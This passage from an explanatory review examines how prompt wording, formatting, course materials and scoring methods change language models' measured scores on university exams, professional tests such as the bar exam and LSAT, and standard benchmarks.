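|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 63.5% | 70.9% |
| Metacognitive | 68.3% | 67.7% |

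Human graders scored the metacognitive answers higher on average, while GPT-4 scored the chain-of-thought answers higher. The human result depends heavily on one course, Mathematics of Data, where the metacognitive answers got 94.5% and the chain-of-thought answers got 52.1%. Without that course, the human averages are about one point apart, while GPT-4's average is still nearly four points higher for chain of thought.

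Even so, if the human marks are right, GPT-4 marked one strategy 7.4 points too high and the other 0.6 points too low. That 8-point difference in marking error is larger than the 6.3-point gap between the best and worst of the eight strategies on open answers. The open-answer ranking, including the good result for expert prompting, could reflect GPT-4's marking as much as the prompts. The multiple-choice results are much more reliable because marking them only requires matching letters to an answer key.

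### What the majority vote and the maximum measure

The majority vote scored 0.7 points more than zero-shot chain of thought alone, a small gain for seven extra prompts. The results differed between the two question types. Calculated from the scores by course, the vote's score was 67.6% on multiple choice, nearly three points above the best single strategy, but 64.4% on open answers, about a point below the average strategy.

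Only the multiple-choice figure describes something a student could do, because the open-answer "vote" was over grades.

Borges and colleagues used the vote to estimate how many courses GPT-4 could pass. It scored at least 50% in 89% of the courses with multiple-choice questions and in 77% of those with open questions. At a pass mark of 70%, the multiple-choice figure fell to 38%. These estimates leave out projects and laboratory work and ignore how each course weights its exams and assignments, so they don't predict actual grades.

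The maximum of 85.1% is 19.3 points above the vote, and only someone who can recognise the right answers could gain those points. When EPFL announced the results, Borges and colleagues described an 85% success rate as possible for a student with some knowledge of the subject. That seems optimistic, because if eight answers to a four-option question include three different options, the student still has to solve most of the original question. The 85.1% is also an average mark, in which a best answer that was only mostly correct still earned 0.66.

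GPT-3.5's results give another reason to distrust the maximum. The maximum scores in this comparison again come from the figures by course:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, best single strategy | 64.8% | 49.8% | 15.0 |
| Multiple choice, per-question maximum | 86.6% | 84.0% | 2.6 |
| Open answer, best single strategy | 69.1% | 54.5% | 14.6 |
| Open answer, per-question maximum | 85.6% | 73.8% | 11.8 |

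Taking the maximum over the eight prompts almost eliminates a 15-point difference between the models on multiple-choice questions, but most of the difference remains on open-answer questions, where a lucky guess is much harder to make. The obvious explanation is luck, since eight random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer about 90% of the time. The 19 points are therefore a bad estimate of GPT-4's elicitation gap, and no single prompt in the study came close to 85%.

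A survey of reports that master's students had written for a class project gives a more realistic picture of student use. It suggested that students were most likely to use zero-shot, expert and zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts, which need the least preparation. GPT-4 scored about 55%, 58% and 64% with these three prompts, respectively, across all the questions. The students surveyed were taking a course on language processing, so others may well know fewer prompting techniques.

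### Reasons the scores could be too low or too high

Borges and colleagues give three reasons why students might do better than these scores. The team used only published strategies, most were non-interactive, and each had to work at scale across every question.

Other choices push the scores up. Leaving out questions with figures probably did, and so did GPT-4's slightly generous marking. On questions with several correct choices, the team gave credit in proportion to the number of correct choices selected and deducted nothing for wrong ones. Taken literally, this rule gives full marks to a model that selects every option. All the questions came from previous years, so some may also have been in the models' training data. The study can't show whether a student using GPT-4 in a real EPFL course would have scored above or below 65.8%.

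### Newer models on university coursework

In the November 2024 announcement, Borges and colleagues already expected a rerun to give higher scores. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the EPFL questions on newer models, but studies of other courses also suggest that scores would be higher.

In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025) submitted anonymous AI-written solutions for grading alongside students' take-home exams in an undergraduate algorithms course at ETH Zurich. GPT-4o scored below the pass mark. The early reasoning model o1-preview passed and beat the median student on some exercises, although both models made unjustified claims. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) also found that newer models were clearly more accurate on undergraduate physics.

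By 2026, some coursework was too easy to reveal differences between models. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) sampled ten answers to each assignment question from several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, and found near-perfect accuracy on Python questions at every level of difficulty. *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar conclusion by MIT's committee on AI about the university's own assignments.

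Given these results, the EPFL pattern is unlikely to repeat today. The biggest effect in the study came from asking GPT-4 to reason, which current reasoning models do without being asked. When a model already gets nearly everything right, tailoring can barely raise its score. Tailoring could still help with questions that depend on a course's own conventions or on something said in a lecture, but the EPFL prompts contained no such information.

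### What a direct test of course tailoring would have needed

A direct test would start from a prompt that already asks for reasoning and change only the course information. One version would add the course name, another the notation and marking rules, and another the lecture notes. A control would add notes of the same length from an unrelated course. If those raised the score as much as the right notes did, their content would not explain the gain. One-shot prompting needed a similar control, with a random example instead of the most similar one.

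An instructor testing a prompt written for a course would need practice questions to try it on and held-out questions for the final score. The prompt should contain only what students have, to avoid leakage. The instructor should run each prompt several times per question, and human graders should mark the open answers without knowing which prompt produced them.

The test would also need a lot of questions. Suppose that two prompts are about equally good overall, but one succeeds where the other fails on a fifth of the questions. With *n* questions and one run of each prompt, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is roughly

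$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{n}}$$

The margin is about 1.5 points for all 3,460 multiple-choice questions, so the EPFL question bank was large enough to reveal quite a small average benefit from tailoring. For a single course with 60 questions, the margin is about 11 points. Repeated runs would shrink it somewhat by averaging out chance differences between answers, but would not remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few questions.

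The larger burden would have been on people's time, because instructors in 50 courses would each have had to write and test a prompt. Borges and colleagues avoided that work by choosing strategies that a program could apply to every question.

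## Single courses and professional exams answered under several prompts

A team that studies one course or exam can tailor its prompts far more closely than the EPFL researchers could for fifty courses. It can select the relevant lecture notes or write a long prompt for one test. In most published cases, this tailoring changed the score by only a couple of points. The clearest exception is an older study of GPT-4 on the American bar exam, where a heavily tailored prompt beat a bare one by almost nine points.

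### Lecture notes in a control-systems course

In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025) had the free version of ChatGPT, which they identify as GPT-4, do the work for a University of Illinois course in autumn 2024. The course teaches third-year aerospace students to design controllers that keep a vehicle stable. The work consisted of about 115 items, including 92 homework questions, two midterms, a final exam and three programming projects.

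The researchers gave ChatGPT each question as a screenshot, as typed text with simplified mathematical notation, or as typed text preceded by lecture notes on the concepts tested. They also compared a single attempt with what they call "multi-shot" prompting, which here means follow-up messages, not worked examples. On homework, the follow-ups used the right-or-wrong feedback that the course's online platform gives students. On exams, the researchers asked the model to check its mathematics.

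The notes and the question did not fit into one message, so the researchers tested the notes only with follow-ups. The fair comparison is therefore with typed questions that also had follow-ups:

| Type of work | Typed, one attempt | Typed, follow-ups | Notes, follow-ups | Gain from notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework: one correct choice | 91.2% | 94.8% | 96.5% | 1.7 |
| Homework: several correct choices | 86.7% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 1.9 |
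| Homework: numerical | 84.2% | 87.5% | 89.3% | 1.8 |
| Homework: code | 88.2% | 91.3% | 93.2% | 1.9 |
| Projects: code | 56.2% | 57.6% | 58.5% | 0.9 |
| Projects: report | 62.8% | 64.9% | 65.8% | 0.9 |
| Midterms | 86.7% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 1.0 |
| Final: written | 83.8% | 84.6% | 86.5% | 1.9 |
| Final: automatically graded | 94.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 1.2 |

The third column is 5.3 points higher than the first on the single-choice homework, but 3.6 of those points came from the follow-ups, not the notes. Typing out a screenshot added 0.8 to 1.8 points on single attempts, about as much as the notes did.

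Puthumanaillam and colleagues give no margins of error, and a difference of 1.9 points on 92 homework questions is less than two questions. Still, the scores in all nine rows rose. If the notes did nothing and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all nine would rise about once in 500 times. The notes therefore seem more likely to have a small benefit than none.

With the notes, ChatGPT's course grade was 82.24%. The paper gives a class average of 84.99%, while the AlphaGalileo press release, *Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost*, gives 84.85%. The component scores fit a weighting of 20% for homework, 50% for exams and 30% for projects. On those weights, the notes added 1.1 to 1.6 points to the final grade, so ChatGPT would have finished at about 81% without them, which is still a B.

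Most of the model's shortfall came from the projects, where it scored 64.34% against a class average of 80.99%. Its reports contained precise but invented values, advanced concepts that the course didn't cover, and weak justifications for design choices. Notes on basic concepts were unlikely to fix these problems. According to AlphaGalileo, the model had the course material but still wrote about "quasi periodic oscillations", a phrase that appeared nowhere in the course.

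The written part of the final exam consisted mainly of midterm problems with small changes, and students had received the midterm solutions. The researchers gave ChatGPT the same solutions but, surprisingly, saw a negligible improvement, for which they report no figure. They conclude that the model had trouble reusing a solution pattern. It may instead already have been able to choose the right methods but lost marks in carrying them out, in which case another worked solution would not help.

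The notes were fairly generous help because someone had chosen them to match each piece of work, much like pasting in only the formulas a question needs.

### Course material in other subjects

Reference material can raise scores more when a model has less knowledge of the subject. Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026), in *UQMIA*, tested 20 small open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 100 multiple-choice questions about how to measure a medical-imaging program's uncertainty. For each question, a search program supplied five passages of roughly 300 words from the team's own 19-session tutorial. Mean accuracy rose from 68.0% to 74.2%, and 18 of the 20 models improved.

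Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions rather than taking them from a real exam. It worked from the original research papers so that the tutorial would not determine what it asked. But the tutorial teaches the same methods, and the search program looked for passages using the four answer options as well as the question, so a model could receive a passage that contained the answer. The six-point gain is therefore a fair estimate for an open-book test with a good index, but a poor one for a closed-book exam.

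*Answering Students' Questions on Course Forums Using Multiple Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports a significant improvement when a model could consult course content and answered questions from past years. It found that answers without this material were generic and missed the depth and scope of the course. Forum questions often concern what a particular instructor said or wants, which a model cannot know from its training. Exam questions are usually more self-contained, so the result may not apply to them.

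Some exams depend on a course's own material. In *A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems* (2024), ChatGPT earned 12 points out of 30 on a sustainability question that relied on the assigned readings. The grader thought the answer looked like the work of a student who had once taken a general ethics course but had done none of the reading. Giving ChatGPT the readings for a question like that could easily raise its score by more than the one or two points that the Illinois notes added.

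Other evaluators gave the model fewer materials than the students had, which made the exam harder. In the ETH Zurich algorithms course, students had two weeks and all the course materials, while Ding and colleagues gave the model lecture notes only for exercises that explicitly required a result from them. They also did no prompt engineering. Balart, Baier and Castillo (2024), in *WIP*, gave GPT-4 an engineering competencies exam from a Chilean university. Students take it with a standard reference handbook, which the prompts did not include. GPT-4 scored 63.06% on 857 questions, above the 60% pass mark. It might have scored higher with the handbook, but the study did not test this.

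### A bare prompt and an elaborate one on the bar exam

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's score on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam for lawyers in many American states, as 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, disputed the percentile. That figure matched the February sitting, which many people take after failing in July, and he put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates. The model is no longer current, but his experiments with prompts are still useful because they include both a null result and a large effect on the same exam.

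He first repeated the original test on the 200 multiple-choice questions. One prompt asked for the three best answers in order, and the other also asked for a justification and a legal citation. Over 50 trials at five temperatures, GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost the same as the 75.7% in the original test. Neither the prompt nor the temperature had a significant effect.

Martínez suspected that the two prompts were too similar to show an effect, so he wrote two that differed much more. The minimal prompt was only "Please answer the following question." In the maximal prompt, he told the model to respond as if it were taking the bar exam, separated the instructions from the question, gave a template for the answer, and included several sample questions with explained answers. Over five trials each, GPT-4 scored 70.9% with the minimal prompt and 79.5% with the maximal one. The 95% confidence intervals,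 68.1–73.7% and 77.1–82.1%, do not overlap.

The maximal prompt changed everything at once, so the experiment can't show which part helped. In earlier trials, prompts with the template and the exam context but no sample questions scored about 76%. As a rough estimate, perhaps five of the 8.6 points came from context and formatting, and the rest from the examples.

Among candidates who passed the exam, the same 8.6-point difference moved GPT-4 from the 48th percentile with the minimal prompt to the 82nd with the maximal one. Human scores cluster in the middle of the range, so a few extra correct answers move a model ahead of many people. Whether a model "beats most lawyers" can therefore depend heavily on the prompt, even when the raw score changes only modestly.

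*GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) found that better prompts and settings also helped GPT-3.5, a previous-generation model, on a full practice exam. Its headline score of 50.3% came from the best combination of prompt and settings, so a user with an ordinary prompt should have expected a somewhat lower score.

### "Step by step" in data-structures exams

Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, report comparable results for prompts with and without the line "Solve it step by step." They took 200 questions from Tel Aviv University exams of 2001–2018 and ran each one five times with and without that line. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o averaged 56.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61.5%, compared with 28% for guessing. Both models date from mid-2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems.

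Scores had plenty of room to improve, so a ceiling can't explain the null result. Gabay and colleagues assume that the developers had already built such techniques into the models. The prompt wording may be a simpler explanation, because the basic prompt already left the model free to reason, as with the open questions at EPFL. It said "Solve the question", and only a second message asked for the final answer as a number. Gabay and colleagues also capped Claude's replies at 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), which limited how much extra reasoning a prompt could add.

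Their breakdown by topic would let a careless reader find almost any effect:

| Topic | Questions | GPT-4o, basic | GPT-4o, step by step | Claude, basic | Claude, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bounds for sorting | 17 | 51% | 69% | 60% | 68% |
| Selection algorithms | 21 | 49% | 38% | 46% | 55% |
| Arrays and linked lists | 22 | 65% | 72% | 80% | 69% |
| Complexity analysis | 66 | 63% | 65% | 68% | 67% |

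The extra line appears to hurt GPT-4o and help Claude on selection algorithms, and to do the reverse on arrays. It makes almost no difference on the topic with the most questions. Across all sixteen topics, weighted by number of questions, GPT-4o's average score is about two points higher with the line and Claude's is about one point lower.

### Three prompts on the law-school admission test

The LSAT, which American law schools use for admissions, tests logical reasoning and reading comprehension and requires no legal knowledge. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave the test to eight reasoning models from 2025. Six were large, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

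Ku compared three prompts. The minimal one had no system prompt and simply asked for the answer. The structured one described the model as an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and gave it a five-step method. The constrained one told it to reply with a single letter and nothing else. These are the scores on 1,037 questions from ten past tests:

| Model | Minimal | Structured | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
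| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

To check whether any of these differences were more than chance, Ku used Cochran's Q, a test for several sets of right-or-wrong marks on the same questions. A question that a model gets right under all three prompts, or wrong under all three, can't favour any of them, so the test looks only at the rest. If the prompts were equally good, the successes on those remaining questions should be spread about evenly. For three prompts the statistic is

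$$Q = \frac{3\left[(C_1-\bar{C})^2+(C_2-\bar{C})^2+(C_3-\bar{C})^2\right]}{d}$$

Here each *C* is the number of correct answers under one prompt, *C̄* is their average, and *d* is the number of questions on which the prompts led to different marks. If the prompts were equally good, Q would exceed 5.99 only about 5% of the time.

No model came close to that on the full set, but Gemini exceeded it on the 633 logical-reasoning questions. Its scores correspond to 627, 617 and 621 correct answers, and Ku's Q value of 9.50 implies that the marks differed between prompts on just 16 questions. Kimi K2 Thinking also narrowly exceeded it on the logical-reasoning questions. Both models scored lowest with the expert persona and its five-step method. Testing eight models on two parts of the test gives sixteen such comparisons, so one false positive would not be surprising, and these two results may well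 be due to chance.

A non-significant Q doesn't establish that the prompts are equally good, because a test with too little data will also fail to find a difference. Ku therefore added an equivalence test, which assumes that two prompts differ by at least a set margin, here 2 percentage points in either direction, and checks whether the data rule that out. For the prompts to count as equivalent, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely between −2 and +2.

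On overall scores, the five strongest models passed this test for every pair of prompts, and QwQ-32B passed for two of the three pairs. Ku's main text reports more passes than the appendix for five of the models, but the appendix supports these overall results. The two small models did not pass for any pair, although their average scores hardly changed.

They failed because their answers changed so often between prompts. Judging by Ku's figures, the prompts led to different marks on about 15 of the 1,037 questions for GPT-5 and about 400 for the 7-billion-parameter model. As in the EPFL calculation, the margin of error grows with the share of questions on which two prompts lead to different marks. The 90% interval extends about half a point on either side of the observed difference for GPT-5, and 2.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. Even if both prompts had produced identical scores,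 the smaller model's interval would have extended beyond the 2-point margin, and it would have needed at least 1,700 questions to fit within it.

Much of this variation was unrelated to wording. In a separate experiment, Ku ran the 7-billion-parameter model five times on each question, and it gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of the questions, compared with 93% for GPT-5.

### When there is no room left to improve

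The equivalence results for the strongest models show less than they seem to. The two-point margin for equivalence is about 21 of the 1,037 questions, and GPT-5 missed only 12 with the minimal prompt. A prompt that corrected all 12 errors would have raised its score by 1.2 points and still counted as equivalent, so for GPT-5 the test could only have shown that the other prompts did not lower the score much.

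This is a ceiling effect. An evaluator studying prompts near the ceiling should count errors instead of comparing percentages, since going from 12 errors to 6 is a big improvement but barely changes the score. A reliable comparison would also need far more than 1,037 questions to produce enough errors.

The weaker models in the study are therefore better evidence about tailoring. QwQ-32B missed about 70 questions, and neither the expert persona nor the five-step method produced a net gain of more than one or two. The small models missed around 400 each. The structured prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of about −2 to +4. That result is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with a gain of nearly nine points like the one on the bar exam.

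Switching off the reasoning phase, which Ku could do for two models, did lower the scores. GPT-5 dropped from 98.8% to 95.5%, and Claude Opus 4 from 97.9% to 95.4%. The single-letter prompt did not lower scores as much because the models still reasoned before giving the letter. Ku did not compare the three prompts with reasoning switched off, where they might have mattered more.

### Few questions, old questions and one institution

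Single exams are short, so their scores can differ widely by chance. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 75% on the bar exam's multiple-choice section, based on 15 correct answers out of 20 sample questions. The 95% margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the score's closeness to GPT-4's 75.7% is not meaningful.

In Ku's study, a prompt effect found on one exam did not appear on a larger set of questions. The models answered 1,037 older questions and the 77 questions of the April 2025 LSAT. On the April 2025 exam, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt and 70.1% when told to reply with one letter, and Cochran's Q was significant. A researcher who used only that exam could have reported a 17-point gain from a one-line instruction. On the larger set, the same instruction produced a score half a point lower than the minimal prompt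 did.

The perfect score in Ku's title also did not hold across every prompt and run. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly with the minimal prompt, but 76 with the structured prompt, 74 with the constrained one, and 75 in the first run of another experiment. DeepSeek-R1 got a perfect score with two of the three prompts. These are excellent results, but the difference between 97% and 100% was only two questions, which a model could answer correctly in one run and incorrectly in another.

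Balart and colleagues compared prompts with and without the questions' images on seven sittings of the Chilean exam, each with roughly 110 questions. Including the images raised GPT-4's score by 7.3 points in the first semester of 2021 but lowered it by 4.5 in the second semester of 2022. Across all the questions, the gain was 1.3 points, so a case study of either semester alone would have been misleading.

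Memorisation is harder to fix by adding questions. It can inflate scores, but it can also hide the effect of a prompt, because a model that remembers an answer can give it under almost any wording. Ku checked for this by comparing scores on older LSATs, which the models might have seen in training, with scores on the April 2025 test, which came out after their training data ended. None of the six large models did more than 2.5 points better on the older questions. This suggests little memorisation, but one question on the newer test is worth 1.3 points, so the check would miss a small amount. The Tel Aviv exams are old enough to have circulated widely, but GPT-4 translated them from Hebrew for the study, which makes word-for-word recall less likely.

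An evaluator also can't learn from more runs at one institution what the results would be in other courses. Many textbooks cover introductory control theory, so the Illinois notes may have repeated material GPT-4 had already learned in training. A seminar built around its own readings could give the opposite result with the same model and style of prompt.

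## Experiments that change only the wording or format

Most single-exam studies changed several parts of the prompt at once or had too few questions to tell a small effect from luck. In a controlled rewording experiment, researchers keep the model, the questions and the scoring method fixed, and run every question with several prompts that mean the same thing. If the scores differ, the cause is the wording, the layout or chance variation between runs.

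Researchers often report the spread, which is the best prompt's score minus the worst prompt's. The spread tends to grow as they try more prompts, so some report the standard deviation of the scores instead. Researchers who test several models can also check whether the models rank in the same order under every prompt.

Early experiments that changed only a prompt's wording or format found very large differences in scores. Later work traced much of the variation to how researchers had scored the answers. Rewording still changes which questions a model gets right, even when its total score stays almost the same.

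### Colons, spaces and capital letters

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested prompts that differed only in layout. Each prompt had labelled fields, such as "Passage:" followed by a text and "Answer:" followed by a gap for the model to fill. The researchers used a set of rules to vary the punctuation after each label, the spacing between fields, the capitalisation and the numbering of any options. They kept the same worked examples and the same words in the labels.

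They applied these rules to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The models, all now obsolete, were three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon, and GPT-3.5. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points.

Some differences were extreme. On a task that involved sorting passages into four types of stereotype, the smallest LLaMA-2 model scored 4.3% when a colon followed each label and 82.6% without the colons. If the four types were about equally common, guessing would have scored 25%, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the 4.3%. The colons seem to have pushed the model towards the wrong labels.

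Ten formats are a small sample of the possible layouts, but testing hundreds of them on every question is expensive. Sclar and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, a search method that spends most of its effort on the formats that look most extreme:

1. The program starts with a rough estimate of each format's accuracy, in the form of a probability distribution.
2. It draws a random value from each distribution and picks the format with the highest draw.
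3. It tests that format on a small batch of new questions.
4. It updates the format's distribution with the results and returns to step 2.
5. When half the budget is gone, it uses the other half to look for the worst format in the same way.

The distribution for format *i* is

$$\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha + \text{right}_i,\ \beta + \text{wrong}_i)$$

where α and β represent the initial estimate. If both start at 1 and the format gets 15 questions right and 5 wrong, the average of the distribution is 16/22, or 73%. It is still wide after 20 questions, so the program will sometimes give a format another chance after a poor start. With 51,200 answers to spend on 320 formats, this search came within one point of the true spread. Dividing the answers equally between formats came within four.

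With 320 formats per task, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2. The largest LLaMA-2 model, run in compressed form, had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6. The 87.6-point spread is the largest in the main results, although the paper's summary cites 76 points for a smaller LLaMA-2 model. The two medians are not directly comparable because the researchers scored the models differently.

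Format could also change which model scored higher. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models led the other by at least two points under one format, it trailed by at least two points under another format about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Two research groups could therefore have published opposite, statistically significant conclusions because their prompts used different punctuation.

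Sclar and colleagues found no general rule for a good format. A layout that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. They also looked at sequences of three formats, each one change away from the last. Scores rose or fell steadily in about a third of these sequences, which is what random ordering would produce. Someone who tries to improve a layout one small change at a time therefore can't expect each change to build on the previous one.

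The effect of formatting also depended on the scoring method. When the scoring program required a response to begin with exactly the expected answer, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least five points. When the program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the valid answers, 11% did.

### Paraphrased instructions and model rankings

Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions but not the test questions. For most tasks, GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases, and a person removed the incorrect ones. This left about 240 versions for each of 10 simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and about 175 for each of 15 harder reasoning tasks. The researchers ran every version on 100 examples with up to 16 open models. They also ran smaller tests on four OpenAI models and on 14 other tasks with paraphrases written by people.

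Changing the word "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the score of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 points. In another task, the OpenAI model text-davinci-002 had to choose which of two words rhymed with a third. It scored 8% when a comma came before the two options and 85% when a colon did. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the 8% result suggests that the model was doing something other than choosing between the two words, or that the scoring program did not recognise its answers.

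To measure how far the paraphrases agreed on the ranking of models, Mizrahi and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's *W*:

$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}},\qquad S = (R_1-\bar{R})^2 + \dots + (R_n-\bar{R})^2,\qquad S_{\max} = \frac{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}{12}$$

Here *m* is the number of prompts, *n* is the number of models, *R<sub>i</sub>* is the sum of model *i*'s ranks across the prompts, and *R̄* is the average of those sums. *S*<sub>max</sub> is the value of *S* when every prompt produces the same order. With two prompts and three models, if both prompts produce the same order, the sums are 2, 4 and 6, and *W* is 1. If the orders are opposite, every sum is 4 and *W* is 0.

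*W* ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the reasoning tasks. The rankings also disagreed on many of the tasks that had human-written paraphrases, so machine-written instructions were not the only cause. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 with one paraphrase and ninth with another. That comparison is less informative than *W*, because the researchers picked the most contradictory pair from thousands, and each score came from only 100 examples.

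The rankings may have been more stable on the reasoning tasks because every prompt included an example of the required answer format. The researchers added the example because the models struggled so much with these tasks. If unclear formats caused some of the disagreement on other tasks, the example would have reduced it here. But the tasks and the set of models also differed, so the comparison can't show whether the example made the rankings more stable.

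For the reasoning tasks, a response counted as correct only if its text exactly matched the reference answer. Mizrahi and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is somewhat strict but consider it fair. It is fair in that it applies to every model, but a model that doesn't normally write its answers in the expected form will lose more marks.

### How a correct answer loses marks

Suppose a question about a story has the reference answer "50 years" and the model replies "Fifty years". Exact matching gives it no marks.

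A more lenient method counts the words that the two answers share. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, applied it to NarrativeQA, a test about novels and film scripts. The program puts both answers in lower case and removes punctuation and articles. It then calculates precision *P*, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and recall *R*, the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. The score combines the two:

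$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference answer is "50 years", the correct answer "fifty years" matches one word out of two, so *P* and *R* are both 0.5 and it gets half a mark. The wrong answer "20 years" gets the same score. A full sentence such as "It took him fifty years" scores 0.29, lower than the wrong answer, because only one of its five words appears in the reference.

A prompt that produces short replies will therefore score higher than one that produces full sentences, even if the model understands the story equally well either way. An evaluator who looks only at the scores would conclude that the model is sensitive to wording.

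Many evaluators score multiple-choice tests by log-likelihood, without letting the model write a reply. A program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. One of Hua and colleagues' templates tells the model to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D at that point may be a poor guide to its eventual choice.

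This seems to conflict with Hu and Frank's finding that comparing probabilities brought out more ability in small models than asking them to answer. But their models had not been trained to follow instructions. A model that has learned to reply in sentences may do better when it can write one.

### Twelve templates scored in two ways

Hua and colleagues scored the same tests by conventional methods and with another language model as a judge to find out how much of the apparent sensitivity came from scoring. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (LLaMA-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash).

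Three of the six benchmarks were multiple choice. ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA test basic science, and GPQA Diamond is the set of 198 doctoral-level questions that Meincke and colleagues used. The other three benchmarks required written answers. These were NarrativeQA, the mathematics test MATH, and SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions.

GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts to make twelve templates for each benchmark. The multiple-choice templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the reply format. The NarrativeQA templates also varied the tone, and one imitated a game-show host. The MATH templates changed the worked examples as well as the headings, so that comparison involved more than rewording.

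The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and checked whether the reply matched the answer. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its mean accuracy was 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point.

The paper also reports a 17-point range for Gemma-2's judged scores, which can't be right. If two of twelve scores are 17 points apart, the standard deviation must be at least 3.5 points. A range of 1.7 points would fit, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

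Hua and colleagues also compared the model rankings for every pair of templates. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. In a ranking of four models, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.8. These are the averages:

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
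| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | Not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | Not available | Not available | 0.81 |

The language-model judge made the rankings much more stable on four benchmarks. On MATH, the conventional scoring program could already recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. A well-designed matching program can therefore sometimes produce stable rankings without a language model.

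The last column overstates how stable the rankings were among similar models. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation for the four open models alone was only 0.50, even with the judge. Adding the three commercial models raised it to 0.90, probably because they beat the open models under almost any prompt. A different template could still change which of two small models scores higher.

Hua and colleagues also tested two older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised the mean score from 37% to 56%. They conclude that sensitivity looks lower today because scoring has improved, not because newer models have fixed a real flaw. This makes the early results less alarming but doesn't fully explain them. Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 models without chat training, which may really be more sensitive to layout.

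A judge could make scores look stable by overlooking real differences, so three students checked a sample of the answers. For each benchmark, they marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. Their majority verdicts generally matched the judge's, with an overall Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Agreement was weakest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67.

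The students' marks also show how often all twelve templates led to the same verdict on a question:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same verdict under all templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which is too strong a conclusion for GPQA Diamond. On almost half of the questions, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others. Its average score stayed fairly stable because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

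### The same questions a hundred times

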